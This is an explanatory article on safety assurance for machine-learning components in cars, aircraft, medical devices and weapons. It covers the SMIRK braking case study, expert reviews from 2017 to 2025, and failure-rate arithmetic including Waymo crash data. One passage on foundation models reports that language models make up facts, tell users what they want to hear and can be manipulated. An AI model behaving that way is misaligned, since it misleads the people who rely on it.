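# Standards and constraints for machine learning in autonomous and safety-critical systems

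## Safety-critical systems and learned components

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, such as aircraft flight controls, car brakes, hospital ventilators, train control or reactor shutdown systems. Engineers have developed strict methods for building these systems over several decades, and regulators in many fields want evidence that a manufacturer followed those methods before the product enters service. Machine learning does not fit easily into this practice, because a learned component gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers want machine learning in cars, aircraft, medical devices and weapons because it can do things nobody has managed to program by hand, such as picking out a pedestrian in a camera image. Science academies, aviation authorities and defence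 laboratories have therefore asked what a developer must show before a learned component may control anything dangerous.

This section uses "safety" in the narrow sense of the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which limits the word to physical harm to people, property and the environment. The report describes the popular use of "AI safety" as also covering privacy, fairness, economic inequality and trustworthiness, which it says deserve urgent attention but are outside its scope. Engineers call a system safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, is below what society will tolerate in that setting. An aircraft that is acceptable in military service may therefore be unacceptable as an airliner.

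### The conventional chain

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a function that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian, and published its complete safety documentation. They warn that SMIRK should never be used in a real vehicle. SMIRK's design is simple. A radar tracks objects ahead, ordinary code calculates how soon the car would reach them, a learned component decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and other ordinary code applies the brakes.

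Work on such a function begins with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways it could hurt someone. The SMIRK team found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal but leaves the driver a chance to brake. It might also brake hard for nothing, which the team called ghost braking. This is somewhat less severe, but the driver can do nothing about it. A system that brakes more readily will miss fewer pedestrians but brake for nothing more often.

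Engineers derive written requirements from the hazards. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Engineers then break such a requirement into parts precise enough to implement. The team defined "imminent" as a time to collision below four seconds, a figure they checked against braking distances at various speeds. A programmer can implement this part in a few lines of code, which in the simplest case divide the distance by the closing speed and compare the result with four. A reviewer can then match the code to the requirement it serves. Engineers call this traceability, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, defines as the ability to track a system's design and behaviour back to requirements or decisions. Testing is also straightforward. An object 30 metres away and closing at 10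 metres per second is three seconds from collision and must trigger the next step, while an object 50 metres away at the same speed must not.

How much of this work is enough depends on the harm at stake, and aviation has gone furthest in grading it. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) sets out the steps of the industry guideline ARP4761A. Analysts list how each aircraft function could fail, classify the severity of each failure, and then examine the proposed architecture and give its parts an assurance level. For software, that level determines how many objectives a developer must meet under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B and 63 at C; the lowest level, E, has none. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its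 circular *AC 20 115D* that the guidance also gives activities for meeting the objectives and describes the evidence that would prove they have been met. The regulator, which in the US is the FAA, judges that evidence before it approves the aircraft.

No one in this process assigns the software a probability of failure. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation sets numerical failure targets for hardware only. The software guidance deliberately avoids them and relies on a rigorous process for finding and correcting development errors. Holloway, a NASA researcher, looked for the justification for this approach and found that DO-178C leaves most of it unstated. Its basic assumption, which Holloway had to infer, is that if other engineers have given the software adequate requirements, confidence that the code is correct amounts to confidence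 that it will not contribute to an unsafe condition. This argument is good for the radar code, but it depends on having a written requirement to check the code against.

Two checks, verification and validation, run through the chain. Verification is checking that a component or system meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the intended use. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British government's defence laboratory, puts the difference as two questions, "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" In SMIRK's simulator trials, the system began braking in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, as its requirement demanded, so verification succeeded every time. In two of those scenarios, where the pedestrian started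 only 15 or 20 metres ahead, the car still hit the pedestrian. Passing more tests of the same requirement would not show whether a system that meets it protects people well enough, which is a question for validation.

Assurance is the confidence that this evidence justifies. Developers often present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

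### How a learned component is made

The team could not build SMIRK's camera half the same way, because nobody can write code that describes what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and distance, so they generated examples instead. Eight simulated people, including a child and a construction worker, each walked or ran through 616 scenarios that varied in speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. Another hundred scenarios featured spheres, cones and other shapes for which the car should not brake. Each image had a label marking the position of any pedestrian.

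The component is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. SMIRK uses an off-the-shelf design with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. Training starts from parameter values that contain no information about pedestrians. A program runs labelled images through the network, computes its errors with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The SMIRK team went through the training images ten times. The trained network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the team had to choose the score above which a detection counts. This threshold sets the balance between missed pedestrians and ghost braking. The team chose 0.448, which kept false alarms on their development images within the limit they had set.

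The developers then need to test the network on images they did not use in training. Dstl compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. Borg and colleagues separated their data by person. They trained the network on three adult figures and used the child and the construction worker only in the final verification set. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran that final test.

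### Where the chain breaks

A conventional component has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the set of training examples takes its place. To restore some of the written specification, the SMIRK team wrote requirements for the data, for instance that the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle at which the camera could catch an upright person. Colleagues reviewed these requirements, but the requirements describe a collection of images and do not state what makes a shape a pedestrian. That information is in the examples, along with any accidental regularities they share, which the model may learn as readily as the intended pattern. No other document contains a full specification either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes specification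 as a persistent bottleneck, with safety requirements scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unwritten expectations.

The link from requirement to code also fails. A designer of ordinary software derives each low-level requirement from the one above and can explain the step. With a learned component, "those links are broken", according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), because the lowest-level requirements are the trained network itself. SMIRK's detector contains 7.5 million numbers, and a reviewer cannot match any of them to a decision about legs, coats or traffic cones. Engineers can still trace the chip and the code that run the network, but only as far back as the network's own definition. Losing these links can also make failures harder to fix. A programmer can look for the faulty line when the radar code fails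 a test, but Dstl notes that it can be hard to know what to change when the detector fails one.

That leaves measuring a learned component's performance, which yields averages. SMIRK's detector had to find at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7 percent within 50. A 93 percent success rate would be unacceptable for division in the radar code. On the verification images, the detector missed 0.18 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, far below the limit. But it missed 16 percent when the edge of the frame cut the pedestrian off. The overall miss rate was low in large part because only 1,031 of the nearly 209,000 images were of this kind.

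Averages can also overstate danger. The detector alone raised false alarms on 0.21 percent of images, above the permitted 0.1 percent, and met the limit only when a second network rejected unfamiliar input. But some of these "false alarms" were real children, far away, whom the detector had outlined too loosely for the scoring rule, and braking for them would have been right. Because an error in scoring a single image is not necessarily a hazard on the road, the team also tested the complete braking system.

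It may seem odd to speak of a failure rate at all for a program that always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai, who studies a learned detector of "No Entry" signs for taxiing aircraft, resolves the puzzle with a definition:

Pr(failure) = Σₓ wrong(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. The term wrong(x) is 1 if the component answers x incorrectly and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. The component's errors are as fixed as those of any program, so the randomness comes entirely from which scenes appear in front of the camera. Developers cannot compute the sum exactly because they would need the right answer for every input. They estimate it from a sample, and the estimate holds for the mix of conditions they sampled from.

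### Operating domain, distribution shift and robustness

A developer has to state the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural asphalt road with clear markings, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daylight with the sun overhead. Pai adds that a good description covers which kinds of input are possible and how often each occurs.

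Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a component and the data it receives in use. Suppose SMIRK's detector misses 16 percent of pedestrians at the edge of the frame and none elsewhere. If such views make up one percent of the total, it misses 0.16 percent overall. On a road where they make up half, it misses 8 percent and exceeds its limit, even though its parameters have not changed. This shift is mild because only the proportions change. The test data contained no examples of dusk, snow or a person lying on the road, so the measured error rate cannot be used to predict how the detector would perform in those cases.

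Robustness is the ability to keep performing correctly when inputs are disturbed within a stated range. For a braking system, the disturbance might be a change in street lighting or in a pedestrian's clothing. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024), Kidd and Spivey drove three production cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin that crossed a dark track. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), published the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A Subaru stopped in time in all but one trial. A Honda and a Mazda did not slow at all when the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those road workers wear. More light did not reliably help. With the mannequin in white, the Honda cut its speed by 95 percent under weak crosswalk lighting and by 62 percent under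 lighting twice as strong. The Honda had earlier earned the second-best grade in the institute's night-time rating, which used a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. The cause is unclear, and track tests cannot establish whether a learned component was at fault, but they do show that a good score under one set of conditions may not predict performance under similar conditions.

### Fixed components and components that keep learning

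The developers of the detector discussed so far trained it, froze its parameters and then tested it. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and separates it from "learning" AI, which keeps adjusting itself in operation. A frozen component fits the existing approval system fairly well because the version engineers examined is the one used in the aircraft or vehicle. The manufacturer may collect data from the field and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the manufacturer can release updates.

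If SMIRK's detector kept learning on the road, its verification results would soon be out of date. Two cars that were identical when they left the factory might later brake differently. Nobody could qualify every version, so the developer would have to assure the learning process itself, including the possibility that the detector learns something false and gets worse. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

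### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though states dispute the exact wording. Although a weapon is meant to cause harm, it can still be a safety-critical system, because it can fail by harming the wrong people or striking the wrong place. The National Academies list missile guidance among such systems. A component that sorts vehicles in a camera image into military and civilian would be developed in the same way as the pedestrian detector, with labelled examples, fitted parameters and a held-out test. It could miss a real target, as the detector can miss a pedestrian, or cause an attack on something that was never a target, the counterpart of ghost braking. Its developers would also have to ask whether images gathered in advance resemble the battlefield, and an opponent has a strong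 reason to make sure they don't. Borg and colleagues could exclude deliberate attacks, as the road-vehicle standard they followed does, but Dstl, writing for defence, treats protection against adversaries as part of assurance.

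## What the official reviews found

Two science academies and a military advisory panel have studied how far machine learning can meet such demands. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Machine learning* in 2017. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* the same year. The US National Academies published the most recent review in October 2025. Only JASON dealt with weapons. The Royal Society excluded defence in a footnote, and the National Academies studied civil systems such as automated vehicles, health-care robots and the power grid, although they count missile guidance as safety-critical.

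None of the three groups did its own tests of learned components. Their conclusions are expert judgments, which depend on whom the groups consulted and what those people had seen.

### What the public asked for and what test data cannot show

The Royal Society launched its own study in November 2015 to find out what machine learning could achieve over the next five to ten years and what stood in the way. Peter Donnelly, a statistician at Oxford, chaired a working group of fourteen that included a professor of law and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Three other members took posts at Amazon, DeepMind or Uber before the report came out. An independent panel reviewed the report. Most of it concerns data, skills, industry and jobs, and only a small part covers the control of dangerous machinery.

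The group also had the polling company Ipsos MORI survey 978 people about their views and then hold discussions in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford. Only 9 percent of those surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", so the discussions, in which people learned about the technology before giving a view, are probably more informative than the poll. Participants saw a greater risk of harm in machines that act on their own in the physical world, such as driverless vehicles. They wanted proper validation and testing and strong evidence of safety, including in some cases evidence that the machine was more accurate than a person. When the stakes were high, they also wanted a human to make the decision or oversee the machine. Asked who should be responsible for a failure, 32 percent of the public named the organisation that the operator and the machine work for, and 3 percent named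 the machine.

The working group named interpretability and verification as research needs. It called many trained systems black boxes because they produce accurate results but users cannot tell which features of a case led to them. One of its examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to suffer complications or die. The model rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk because they had survived more often. Doctors had treated these patients more intensively, so a hospital that relied on the model would have given them less of the treatment they needed. Researchers caught the mistake because they could examine how each input contributed to the prediction. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would probably not have exposed it, since their data would have shown the same pattern.

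Developers usually verify a learned component on held-out data. The group gave two reasons why this is not enough. The first is distribution shift, which developers try to limit by collecting data as broadly as possible. The second is that some systems keep learning after release. Both these systems and the data they receive can change, which makes it difficult to formally guarantee their performance. Of these two problems, only distribution shift affects a frozen component like SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

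Researchers were already trying two ways around these limits. One was to train a system on the worst data it could theoretically encounter, which guarantees a minimum level of performance but may make the system too cautious in ordinary conditions. The other was to build a system that compares its surroundings with its training conditions and raises an alert or switches to more cautious methods when they differ. Engineers now often use a runtime monitor for this, a separate mechanism that checks a learned component and triggers a fallback when its output should not be trusted.

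The group asked research funders to support work on interpretability and robustness. It did not set a standard for driverless cars or medical devices, because it thought the right standard would differ by sector.

### Deep learning and the "ilities"

JASON had published its report three months earlier, in January 2017. The sponsor, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, wanted an account of recent advances in AI for technically trained readers. He also asked the panel to consider how these advances bore on artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and what basic research the department should support. The sponsor specifically asked whether anyone could verify and validate AI agents well enough to be sure they do what people want. The panel answered that this work was "at present, immature".

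Officials, military researchers, academics and Google's Peter Norvig briefed the panel over three days in June and July 2016. All the briefings were unclassified and none covered systems the department was developing, so the panel based its warnings about lethal systems on what it learned about the technology in general.

The panel's main criticism concerned the "ilities", an engineering term for qualities such as reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability, evolvability and attackability. The panel used a scale from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who argued in 1990 that an engineering field begins as a craft, moves on to commercial production by trial and error, and only later becomes a profession based on science. It placed deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, early in the second stage. The panel was unsure whether engineers could verify and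 validate such networks at all with the methods they use for software. It called this "a potential roadblock" to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone has to be liable and accountable for what the system does.

Weapons with some autonomy already existed. The panel mentioned the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot for the demilitarized zone, which can ask a person for a password and shoot if it does not recognise the answer. It also discussed automatic target recognition, for which engineers once had to model every target by hand. A learned component needs only pictures of targets and non-targets, and the military can retrain it when new targets appear. The panel considered this an advantage but told the department that its purchasing process would have to handle regular retraining.

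The panel thought that the ordinary code around a neural network could meet professional standards if developers made the effort. It suspected that it would be harder to get the trained network to meet them, because of problems that more care would not fix.

The argument starts with the network's parameters, whose values depend on the training data, the order in which the program processed it and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job will therefore differ, and will probably disagree about some rare inputs. Nobody can understand exactly how a network works by looking at its millions of parameters. Neither a network nor an ordinary program can be tested on every possible input, but a reviewer can read an ordinary program's code and reason about untested cases. With a network, the reviewer has to rely mostly on testing. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of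 three million numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. The panel concluded that a network's response to all possible inputs is "unknowable".

The panel argued that a tester cannot try a few pictures of pandas and trust the network with everything in between. Nearly all possible images look like noise, and those that show something lie on thin, extremely intricate surfaces among them, rather than in a compact region for each kind of object. The boundary between two categories can therefore run very close to an image that the network classifies correctly. In one example, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon. The panel wrote that such pockets of error will always exist, and that the military probably cannot tolerate mistakes that some commercial users can.

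This last step is weaker than the rest. One altered photograph proves only that one network has such a pocket, not that every network must. "Unknowable" is also too strong, because researchers can sometimes prove that a network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs without testing each one. Elsewhere the panel was more careful and said only that the difficulty may be intrinsic. Even this weaker claim is a good reason to doubt that more testing of the same kind will be enough.

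The panel suggested treating the network as one component of a larger system in which other components supervise it. Engineers can then verify and validate the supervising components by established methods. But a supervising component helps only with errors it can detect independently, as SMIRK shows. If SMIRK's network wrongly reports a pedestrian, the car will not brake unless the radar has also found an object on a collision course. If the network misses a real pedestrian, no other part of the system can compensate, because the radar cannot tell a person from a traffic cone.

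The panel also found two faults in testing on held-out data. The first, which the Royal Society also identified, is that the data may not represent the real world. The second is that some errors are much worse than others. Developers can add training examples to prevent the bad errors they foresee, but commercial experience suggested that they rarely foresee all of them. The panel imagined a convoy of trucks in which only the first has a driver. Following the leader down a highway is easy, but the designers also have to anticipate a traffic light that changes when only part of the convoy has passed, a flat tyre, or a wrong turn that forces every truck to reverse. The panel advised military testers to look for weaknesses outside the expected conditions as well as checking the written requirements.

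### Five findings and four capabilities

The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the National Academies' study. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee, which was drawn mainly from universities and included members from IBM and Microsoft. Its task was to describe the state of machine learning in safety-critical applications, identify the gaps between machine learning and safety engineering, and propose research to close them. The committee consulted researchers, automation experts and safety professionals, and outside experts reviewed its draft. The committee left out cybersecurity and the role of the human operator, saying that each deserved its own study. The report, released on October 22, 2025, describes knowledge and practice as of the end of 2024.

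The committee's first finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile. Its second is that machine learning now equals or beats people at many tasks but brings risks such as classification errors and malicious attacks. The National Academies use a racing drone to show how narrow such a success can be. Its control software, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat it on a slightly altered track.

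The third finding is that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use. Their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events, and developers cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Rare events count for little because training usually reduces the average error. A situation that makes up one in 10,000 examples can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, even if the component gets it wrong every time and someone dies as a result.

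The National Academies propose a different target. Developers would divide a task into scenarios and estimate how much harm a failure would do in each. They would then train the component to keep the total risk tolerable for a whole range of possible mixes of scenarios. In symbols, the requirement is:

Σₛ pₛ · hₛ · eₛ ≤ T, for every mix of scenarios in the stated range

Here pₛ is the share of use that falls in scenario s, hₛ is the harm a failure would cause there, eₛ is the component's failure rate there, and T is the tolerable risk. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians in daylight and 5 percent at dusk, all misses are equally harmful, and the tolerable miss rate is 0.5 percent. If dusk makes up 2 percent of driving, the detector misses about 0.2 percent overall and passes. If dusk can make up 20 percent of driving in winter, the overall miss rate rises to about 1.1 percent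 and the detector fails. The developer must then improve it or stop the car from driving at dusk.

The harm term also addresses JASON's complaint that some errors are much worse than others. The committee concedes that a single model built to cope with every mix may be so conservative that it performs poorly, a drawback the Royal Society had identified in 2017. The method also depends on someone having thought to include conditions such as dusk.

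The fourth finding calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, and the fifth for new standards, regulations and testing methods. Besides training people in the new discipline, companies could teach safety regulations to the engineers they already employ, Jonathan How, a committee member, suggested in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*.

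The National Academies ask researchers to improve four capabilities to make learned components fit for this work. The first is uncertainty quantification. The component should report how uncertain its answer is for each input. Low uncertainty should guarantee high accuracy, and high uncertainty should trigger a protective measure. A confidence score like the one SMIRK's detector gives is not enough by itself, because the detector may not be right nine times out of ten when it gives a score of 0.9.

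Traceability and explanation means that engineers can trace an error to its cause, whether that is the training data or the system leaving its operating domain. Competence modelling is the ability to detect an input that the component's training did not prepare it for. The committee gives the example of an X-ray showing a disease absent from the training images, which a diagnostic system should flag rather than force into a familiar category. The last of the four is robustness.

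Of these capabilities, robustness covers disturbances that the developers foresaw, while competence modelling is meant for cases they did not foresee. Uncertainty quantification also helps with familiar but difficult inputs, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car. Traceability matters most after something has gone wrong, when engineers have to decide what to change.

According to the committee, no existing machine-learning method can improve image recognition from a 97 percent success rate to an error rate of one in a billion, which the committee takes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. Engineers therefore have to build a system that is safer than its learned parts, for instance by adding radar that still works when the camera fails. For open environments, where new things keep turning up, the committee also wants developers to detect them, collect data about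 them and retrain the learned component.

Foundation models are networks with billions of parameters that developers train on immense datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. The committee thinks their versatility could help where conditions vary widely, and it reports that large language models, which are foundation models for text, are good at translating requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications. But the size of the models and their training data has so far made it "virtually impossible" to explain and trace what they do. Language models also generate made-up facts and tend to give users the answers they want, and people can deliberately manipulate the models. The committee concludes that foundation models currently fall short of safety standards. The National Academies add that language models are not yet ready for safety-critical applications and that it is not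 feasible to scale up existing verification methods to give meaningful guarantees about foundation models.

This judgment applies to the models of 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. Complaints about errors can go out of date quickly as models improve, but the complaint about traceability does not go away in the same way, since fewer mistakes do not by themselves make a model easier to trace or verify.

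### What lasted and what changed

The reviews found many of the same problems over eight years. JASON called verification immature in 2017, and the National Academies describe current verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. All three groups worried about inputs that the available data do not represent. JASON and the National Academies both want safeguards around the learned component. JASON recommended that the Defense Department support a discipline of AI engineering, and the National Academies also call for a new discipline.

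The two American groups agree, but they were not wholly independent. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, briefed the panel in 2016 and later sat on the National Academies committee. But he was only one of the committee's members, and they could draw on years of research done since his briefing.

That research has made the problem more specific. JASON could say little more than that the "ilities" were weak and might be hard to improve. The National Academies can point to competitions between programs that verify neural networks, although these mostly use small collections of small images. They also list ten research gaps, several of which describe tools that someone could build and measure, such as better ways to specify what data a component needs. They look beyond the component to the finished system as well. Researchers have mostly studied whether a model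 performs well in expected conditions and, more recently, under slight disturbances, but they have largely neglected whether a system can recover from something nobody predicted. The committee calls the evaluation of complete systems in their intended setting "largely a green field". The SMIRK team's simulator trials of its whole braking function are a modest example of the work the committee wants.

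Uncertainty quantification is the capability with the least obvious precedent in the earlier reports. It is not on the Royal Society's list of research areas or among the "ilities" that JASON named. The Royal Society did list interpretability and robustness, and competence modelling resembles the systems that compare their surroundings with their training conditions.

Some of the 2017 material is now mainly of historical interest. JASON's summary described self-driving vehicles as limited "less by technology than by policy". A later chapter of the report was more cautious, noting that performance was only then becoming acceptable in benign environments, after millions of hours of road experiments and training. JASON expected autonomous military ground vehicles to need at least another decade of hard work. By 2025 machine learning was a key part of automated vehicles in commercial use, and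 the National Academies wrote that some of the risks were still not fully understood or under control.

The reports also leave different gaps. The Royal Society recorded that the public wanted humans involved in important decisions, but the National Academies excluded the human role from their study. The 2025 committee adds nothing directly to what JASON wrote about weapons, although it cites a separate 2023 National Academies report on how the US Air Force tests AI. The committee's technical findings still apply to a weapon's learned components wherever those work in the same way as civil ones.

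### One framework or separate rules for each sector

The Royal Society advised against a single governance framework for machine learning, for three reasons. Machine-learning algorithms are computer programs with an enormous variety of uses, and it would be odd and intrusive to govern all of them together. Most of these uses are uncontroversial, such as planning a journey or running a warehouse. The difficult questions depend on the setting, so transport regulators are better placed to judge the safety of vehicles, and medical regulators to judge diagnostic tools. However, the Society wanted a new general framework for how organisations may collect, combine and use data, because it thought the existing rules were not equipped for the digital world.

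By 2025 some cross-sector rules were in place. The National Academies describe the European Union's AI Act, which sets general, risk-based requirements for AI and leaves sector regulators to deal with the new risks in their own fields. In the United States, the Biden administration moved towards cross-sector regulation with an executive order, which the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. Others in the debate want to regulate only extreme risks.

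The committee considers it essential to harmonise cross-sector standards for machine learning with each sector's safety standards. Otherwise, the maker of a surgical robot might have to satisfy a medical-device rule and an AI rule that define or test the same property differently. The committee does not propose to replace the sector regulators, which it notes work in very different ways. The FAA generally becomes involved early in the development of an aircraft's safety systems, while the US road-safety regulator more often becomes involved near the end of a car's development.

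The two positions are closer than they look. The Royal Society opposed a framework covering every use of machine learning, including shopping recommendations. Its first two reasons are much weaker if the rules cover only systems that can physically harm people, because there are fewer of these and nobody considers their safety trivial. The third reason still applies, and the committee accepts much of it by keeping a role for sector standards.

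They still differ on what should apply to all sectors. Besides harmonised standards, the National Academies want a general principle that manufacturers should show a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, so that regulators do not have to wait for an accident before investigating. The committee suggests something like the institutional review boards that examine experiments on human subjects before they begin. The Royal Society would have left this principle, too, to each sector.

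The committee has the better case on definitions and test methods. Getting a detector to report its own uncertainty is much the same technical problem in a car as in a hospital, so separate regulators gain little by each inventing a way to measure it. The case for sector rules is stronger on how much risk to accept, because a common standard for measuring uncertainty doesn't determine how much of it an airline passenger should have to bear.

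## Failure-rate targets and what testing can show

The National Academies compare an image classifier's 97.0 percent accuracy with a target error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The two figures measure different things, and the accuracy figure is more lenient than it appears.

In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) tested a family of neural networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs to be sorted into 1,000 categories. Their largest network put the correct category first for 84.3 percent of the photographs. The 97.0 percent figure is its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. A car cannot act on five guesses at once, so the stricter score is more relevant, and by that score the network was wrong 15.7 percent of the time rather than 3 percent. However, the network was six years old when the National Academies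 called it today's best, and newer ones are more accurate. Both corrections are small compared with the gap between these error rates and a target of one in a billion.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The target comes from aviation. European regulators set out their reasoning in *AMJ 25.1309*, an advisory text on the design of large aircraft. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and problems with the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10 percent of these. If new designs were to do no worse, all the systems on an aircraft together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step. Analysts assume that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and they divide the allowance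 equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, so 10⁻⁹ is a rough budget for one failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. The US regulator, the FAA, also took its probability ranges from accident history. Its 1988 circular, *AC 25.1309-1A*, says they support engineering judgment and supplement other analyses and tests. The 10⁻⁹ budget is still in use, and European regulators plan to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

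The failure-rate target is expressed as an average probability per flight hour. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a later version of the circular, explains how to calculate it. ImageNet accuracy is a rate per photograph. To convert between them, an engineer must know how many images the system processes in an hour, how the errors cluster, and how often an error leads to an accident. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every misread picture caused a crash and errors were independent, the network could misread only about three pictures in 100 trillion and still meet the target. Real systems can tolerate more errors because most misread pictures are harmless and the software can compare each picture with earlier ones. But successive pictures are very similar, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one may well miss the same pedestrian in the next twenty.

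### How much a clean record proves

The most direct way to show that a system meets a target is to run it and count the failures. Suppose it fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. Testers who want 95 percent confidence find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, and rule out anything higher:

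(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Even if SMIRK's 25 simulator trials had been a random sample of real encounters, the fact that it started to brake in all of them would rule out only failure probabilities above 11 percent. Tan and Le checked their networks on 100,000 further photographs. Classifying all of them correctly would show only that a network's error rate was below 3 in 100,000, so testing on ImageNet could not confirm a rate of one in a billion photographs even for a perfect classifier.

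To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fix the fault, they have changed the system, so strictly speaking the testing has to start again.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the popular shortcut of extrapolating from how quickly programmers were finding and fixing faults. The limit is therefore not specific to neural networks. Aviation deals with it by judging the development process instead, but the link between requirements and a learned component is broken, so the safety argument has to rely on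 test results more than those results justify.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the same arithmetic to cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

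### The record of driverless cars

The robotaxi operator Waymo has now driven almost that far, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because their figure assumes no deaths and Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

Less extreme crashes are common enough to compare with human drivers' crash rates. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The method behind the 3/n rule also works when there have been some failures. For three crashes, it gives an upper limit of about eight over that distance, so luck cannot explain the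 difference. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 93 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries against an expected 169. That count includes crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo car.

The insurance institute IIHS has made its own comparison with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates and events such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which left 736 crashes. They then read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, because human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, while the companies had to report almost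 any contact. In driverless operation, Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

Results varied by city in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), with reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 percent higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the data covered few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because IIHS counted less serious crashes over an earlier period, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Still, the result depends heavily on what is counted. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

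One objection to using the average human driver as a benchmark is that the average includes people who are drunk or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models. No similar comparison exists with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

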